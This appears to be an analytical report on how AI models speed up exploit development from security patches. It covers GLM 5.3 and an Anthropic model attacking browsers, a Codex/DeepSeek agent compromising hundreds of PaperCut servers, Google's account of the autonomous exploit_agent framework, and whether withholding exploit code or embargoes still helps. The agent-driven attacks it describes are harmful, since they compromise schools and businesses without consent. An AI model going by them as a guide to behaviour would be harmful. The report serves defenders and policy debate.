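GLM 5.3 failed most clearly on Google's Chrome. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on attacks like those on Firefox, but the model never achieved a comparable result. They caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and mention that one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was due in November. By then a closed model had already broken Chrome. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes an attack that combined four flaws to run code outside the browser's protections after a user visited a web page. Anthropic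 said the model had needed little human involvement, but did not specify what people did at each step. The model found the four flaws itself, without a patch to guide it, and Google had fixed them before Anthropic published the result.

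## Attacks in the wild and the effect of withholding exploit code

Attackers have also used AI to build exploits from patches. The best-documented case is a campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and businesses use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut's maker warned that someone was already attacking customers through an unknown flaw. There turned out to be two flaws, one that let an outsider bypass the login and another that let them run commands on the server. Those first attacks were zero-days, but the AI-assisted campaign began after the patch.

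### The PaperCut campaign

According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began on 31 August with an empty workspace. The attacker set up a lab with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut and was running commands on a real victim's server just under four hours after starting. The campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, including 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but the attacker took full control of the wider network at only 12 organisations.

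The attacker left a folder on the campaign's server open to the internet, so investigators know what the attacker worked from. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the attacker started with PaperCut's advisories and release notes, searched for public research, and compared the patched and unpatched programs. The attacker then reproduced the attack in a lab and built a tool to check many servers at once.

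Patch diffing was therefore part of the work, but the attacker had other help. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) explained on 28 August how the two flaws fitted together. On 31 August, the day the campaign began, Rapid7 announced a Metasploit exploit for them. It's unclear whether the attacker's exploit or Rapid7's came first. Rapid7's code may have been readable before the announcement, because people propose new Metasploit exploits in a public repository. NCSC Ireland linked to that repository in its advisory. The campaign shows that an attacker used AI and a patch to build an exploit quickly, but not that the attacker did so before any exploit code was public.

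The evidence that the attacker used AI is strong. Blackpoint Cyber found progress notes written from the viewpoint of an assistant working for someone else. One mentioned material "requested by user", and another recorded that the user had interrupted a scan. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes instructions for AI agents found on the same server. GreyNoise identified the AI software as Codex, OpenAI's program for letting a model carry out tasks on a computer, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

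How much the agents did alone is less certain. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, summarised GreyNoise as finding that agents did most of the work on their own. Blackpoint Cyber wrote that the campaign was "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Ordinary scripts did the repetitive work, on up to 200 targets at a time, and the AI helped most when the scripts failed. One file from 1 September sorted 291 failed attacks by cause so that the next version of the tool could deal with each problem.

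### exploit_agent

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly review of how attackers use AI, disclosed a more automated operation. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the system, called exploit_agent. When the developers of a popular web application announced a patch, exploit_agent compared the code before and after, identified the likely flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it, all without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets.

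Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. The system was connected to several AI models, some running on the operator's own machines. Its settings file contained a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". That reads like a chatbot's advice to its user, so AI may have helped build the system as well as run it.

The attacker more clearly started from patches here than in the PaperCut case, because the system was built to do that. It's harder to tell what the system achieved. The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the operator may have broken into some of those sites without an AI-written exploit. Riley doesn't name the flaws, so no one can check whether other people had already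 published exploits for them.

Google suggested that attackers may find it more efficient to point AI at patched flaws than to search for new ones, because a patch limits what the model has to read. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports Google's view that automated attack tools are faster but less stealthy and leave noisy traces. Defenders who monitor their systems may therefore notice the attacks.

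### Attacks where AI's part is less certain

Some PaperCut attacks came before Rapid7 announced its exploit. *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day*, by the security company watchTowr, dates the first attempts on the company's decoy servers to 30 August. In the early hours of the next day, an attacker used both flaws to take over a decoy. watchTowr remarked that a code comparison, the wording of an advisory or a credible rumour is now often enough to build an exploit, "given enough tokens" (enough use of an AI model), but it did not report evidence of AI in these attacks. The attackers may have worked from the patch or Rapid7's explanation, or they may have been the people who already had the zero-day exploit.

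In other cases, investigators have had to infer AI's part from the code. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's exploit for a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication. Google's analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped, because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. This is weaker evidence than the PaperCut attacker's notes, since people can write in that style too. The exploit also predated any patch, so it can't show whether withholding exploit code after a patch works.

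AI also helps attackers use exploit code that others have published. The same Google analysts saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test PoCs. Unit 42 described an attacker whose DeepSeek agent chose targets, looked for existing exploit tools and launched attacks without human intervention. Withholding exploit code would at least deny such an agent a ready-made tool.

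### What the timing figures measure

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026), AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which kinds they find. That alone doesn't settle whether withholding exploit code works. Withholding it could keep attackers from using AI to adapt published exploits, but not from using AI to read patches, and either use could be making attacks come sooner.

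Mandiant's average time to exploitation fell from 63 days to five by 2023, and has since reportedly dropped to minus seven. The latest figure comes from a reader who commented on Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, and cited M-Trends, Mandiant's annual report. The average can be negative only if it includes attacks that began before the patch.

If attackers exploit four flaws 25 days before the patch and six flaws five days after it, the average time from patch to exploitation is minus seven days. If the four zero-day attacks had begun 40 days before the patch instead, the average would fall to minus 13 days, even though attackers still took five days to exploit the other six flaws. Withholding exploit code after a patch can affect only those six.

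The date of the first attack may also not show when most of the harm happens. PaperCut counts as a zero-day in such figures, but the 440 servers GreyNoise reported were compromised after the patch. Few attacks were known before then; Zorz (2026), in *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers*, reported on 31 August that the security company Huntress had found limited exploitation at two customers. A more useful measure would be the time from patch to attack for N-days alone, with separate figures for flaws with and without public exploit code when the attacks began.

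### How much delay withholding buys

A simple formula, devised here and not taken from a published study, shows when withholding delays an attacker. Count days from the patch. The attacker can write an exploit by day a, the researcher would publish on day p, and someone else publishes on day q. If the researcher withholds the code, the attacker has an exploit on day a or day q, whichever comes first. If the researcher publishes, the attacker has one by day p at the latest. The difference is the delay:

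delay = max(0, min(a, q) − p)

These invented examples all assume that the researcher would publish on day 1:

| Case | Attacker's own exploit (a) | Someone else publishes (q) | Delay from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard flaw, without AI | Day 30 | Day 14 | 13 days |
| Same flaw, with AI | Day 5 | Day 14 | 4 days |
| Easy flaw | Day 0.5 | Day 14 | None |
| Attacker unable to write exploits | Never | Day 14 | 13 days |
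| Same attacker, quicker publication | Never | Day 2 | 1 day |

Withholding exploit code for easy flaws does little against anyone who can use a capable model. It can still delay attacks on hard flaws, including those that models failed to exploit in tests. An unskilled attacker who can't get a model to write an exploit has to wait for someone to publish one, so the effect of withholding on such attackers depends on q. AI shortens that wait too, because more people can now write an exploit and publish it. The Erlang/OTP case showed that one researcher's restraint achieves little unless others withhold their exploits too.

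Riley reports that, in the PaperCut case, Huntress and other researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. If one of them had published an exploit on day 1, the attacker GreyNoise tracked might have started about three days earlier. Withholding the exploits made no difference to the attackers who already had the zero-day exploit. The value of a three-day delay depends on how many administrators update in that time. Many would install an emergency patch that quickly on a server exposed to the internet, though organisations usually update far more slowly.

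The formula only distinguishes attackers who have an exploit from those who don't, but public code can help even an attacker who has already written one. The PaperCut attacker, for example, added Rapid7's exploit when the campaign's own proved unreliable. The formula also leaves out the code's value to defenders who would use it.

### Whether embargoes and withholding still make sense

Anil Madhavapeddy concluded from the cohttp case that open-source projects must change how they handle security problems. Simon Willison agreed that the speed of discovery appears incompatible with current embargo practices. Their concern is that an embargo has to hold while developers discuss, write and test a fix, but if a rough description is enough for an AI agent to find the flaw, every extra person who hears about it adds to the risk. Schneier quoted both without giving his own view.

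Madhavapeddy's experiment supports shorter embargoes among fewer people more than it supports abandoning embargoes. Publishing a report immediately would give every attacker the hint he worried might leak. Small projects may also struggle to work faster. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy complained that maintainers of small projects lack access to the most capable models, which might help them find and fix flaws sooner.

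The same reader proposed private development, continuous releases and virtual patching, in which a filter in front of a server blocks attacks until someone updates the software. GreyNoise saw a Cloudflare filter stop the PaperCut attacker at least once. But virtual patching protects only servers that have such a filter, and the people who write the filter's rules must know what the attack looks like.

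Some researchers still wait before publishing details. watchTowr used patch diffing to help reproduce the full PaperCut attack on 27 August (Bazydlo, 2026, *Death By A Thousand PaperCuts*). Bazydlo published the analysis six weeks later, on 9 October. Based on the formula, most of this wait probably had little benefit for the original two flaws, because Rapid7's exploit had been public since 31 August.

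The case for waiting was stronger for the other problems watchTowr found. It got around the first patch within a day, then got around part of the second and discovered another flaw. An exploit for these would have endangered even administrators who had updated promptly, which is a good reason to wait, whether or not it was watchTowr's. Counting time from the first patch can be misleading when that patch doesn't work, because users aren't protected until a later patch does.

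Rapid7 presented its exploit as a way for organisations to check whether they were exposed. It released the code about four days after PaperCut's patch, compared with 115 days after the patch for BlueKeep. It had less reason to wait with PaperCut because attackers were already using the flaws. PaperCut also issued three emergency patches in five days, and the first two did not fully protect servers, so administrators had good reason to test theirs.

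AI weakens this argument for publishing too, because a security company like Huntress can now write its own test exploit in a day. But many of the organisations at risk have no team that could do this. Education accounted for 204 of GreyNoise's 440 compromised servers, and a small school is unlikely to write an exploit to test its print server. A tool that only checks whether a server is vulnerable, without running commands on it, could meet much of the need for testing, though it would still show attackers part of the method.

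### Private fixes and weekly updates

Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI argue that developers should assume attackers will use any security fix in published code. Besides withholding the exploit, they recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release faster, and not patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

Keeping fixes private until release would close the gap that GLM 5.3 exploited in Firefox, but attackers could still compare the old and new versions afterward. Ament and colleagues expect such comparisons to become easier even for closed-source software, as AI gets better at turning compiled programs back into readable code.

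When an open-source project prepares a fix in private, fewer people can review it, so it is more likely to be incomplete. PaperCut prepared its first patch in private during an emergency, and watchTowr found a way around it within a day of its release. Inviting trusted outsiders to review a private fix would help, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak a hint.

Releasing updates more often shortens the gap without hiding the fix. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt this is fast enough. GLM 5.3's quickest attack on Firefox took 12 hours. If a fix becomes public just after one weekly release and ships in the next, an attacker that fast has six and a half days to use the exploit. The gap is longer if the fix must first spend time in a test version, or if users delay restarting the browser.

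Daily releases would leave the same attacker about half a day, but developers would have less time to test each one. PaperCut's emergency patches skipped its normal release process, and customers who installed the first had to update twice more within days. Browser makers can reduce the risk of a faulty update by running automated tests and sending the update to a small share of users first. The remaining users then wait longer, while attackers can study the update as soon as the first users receive it.
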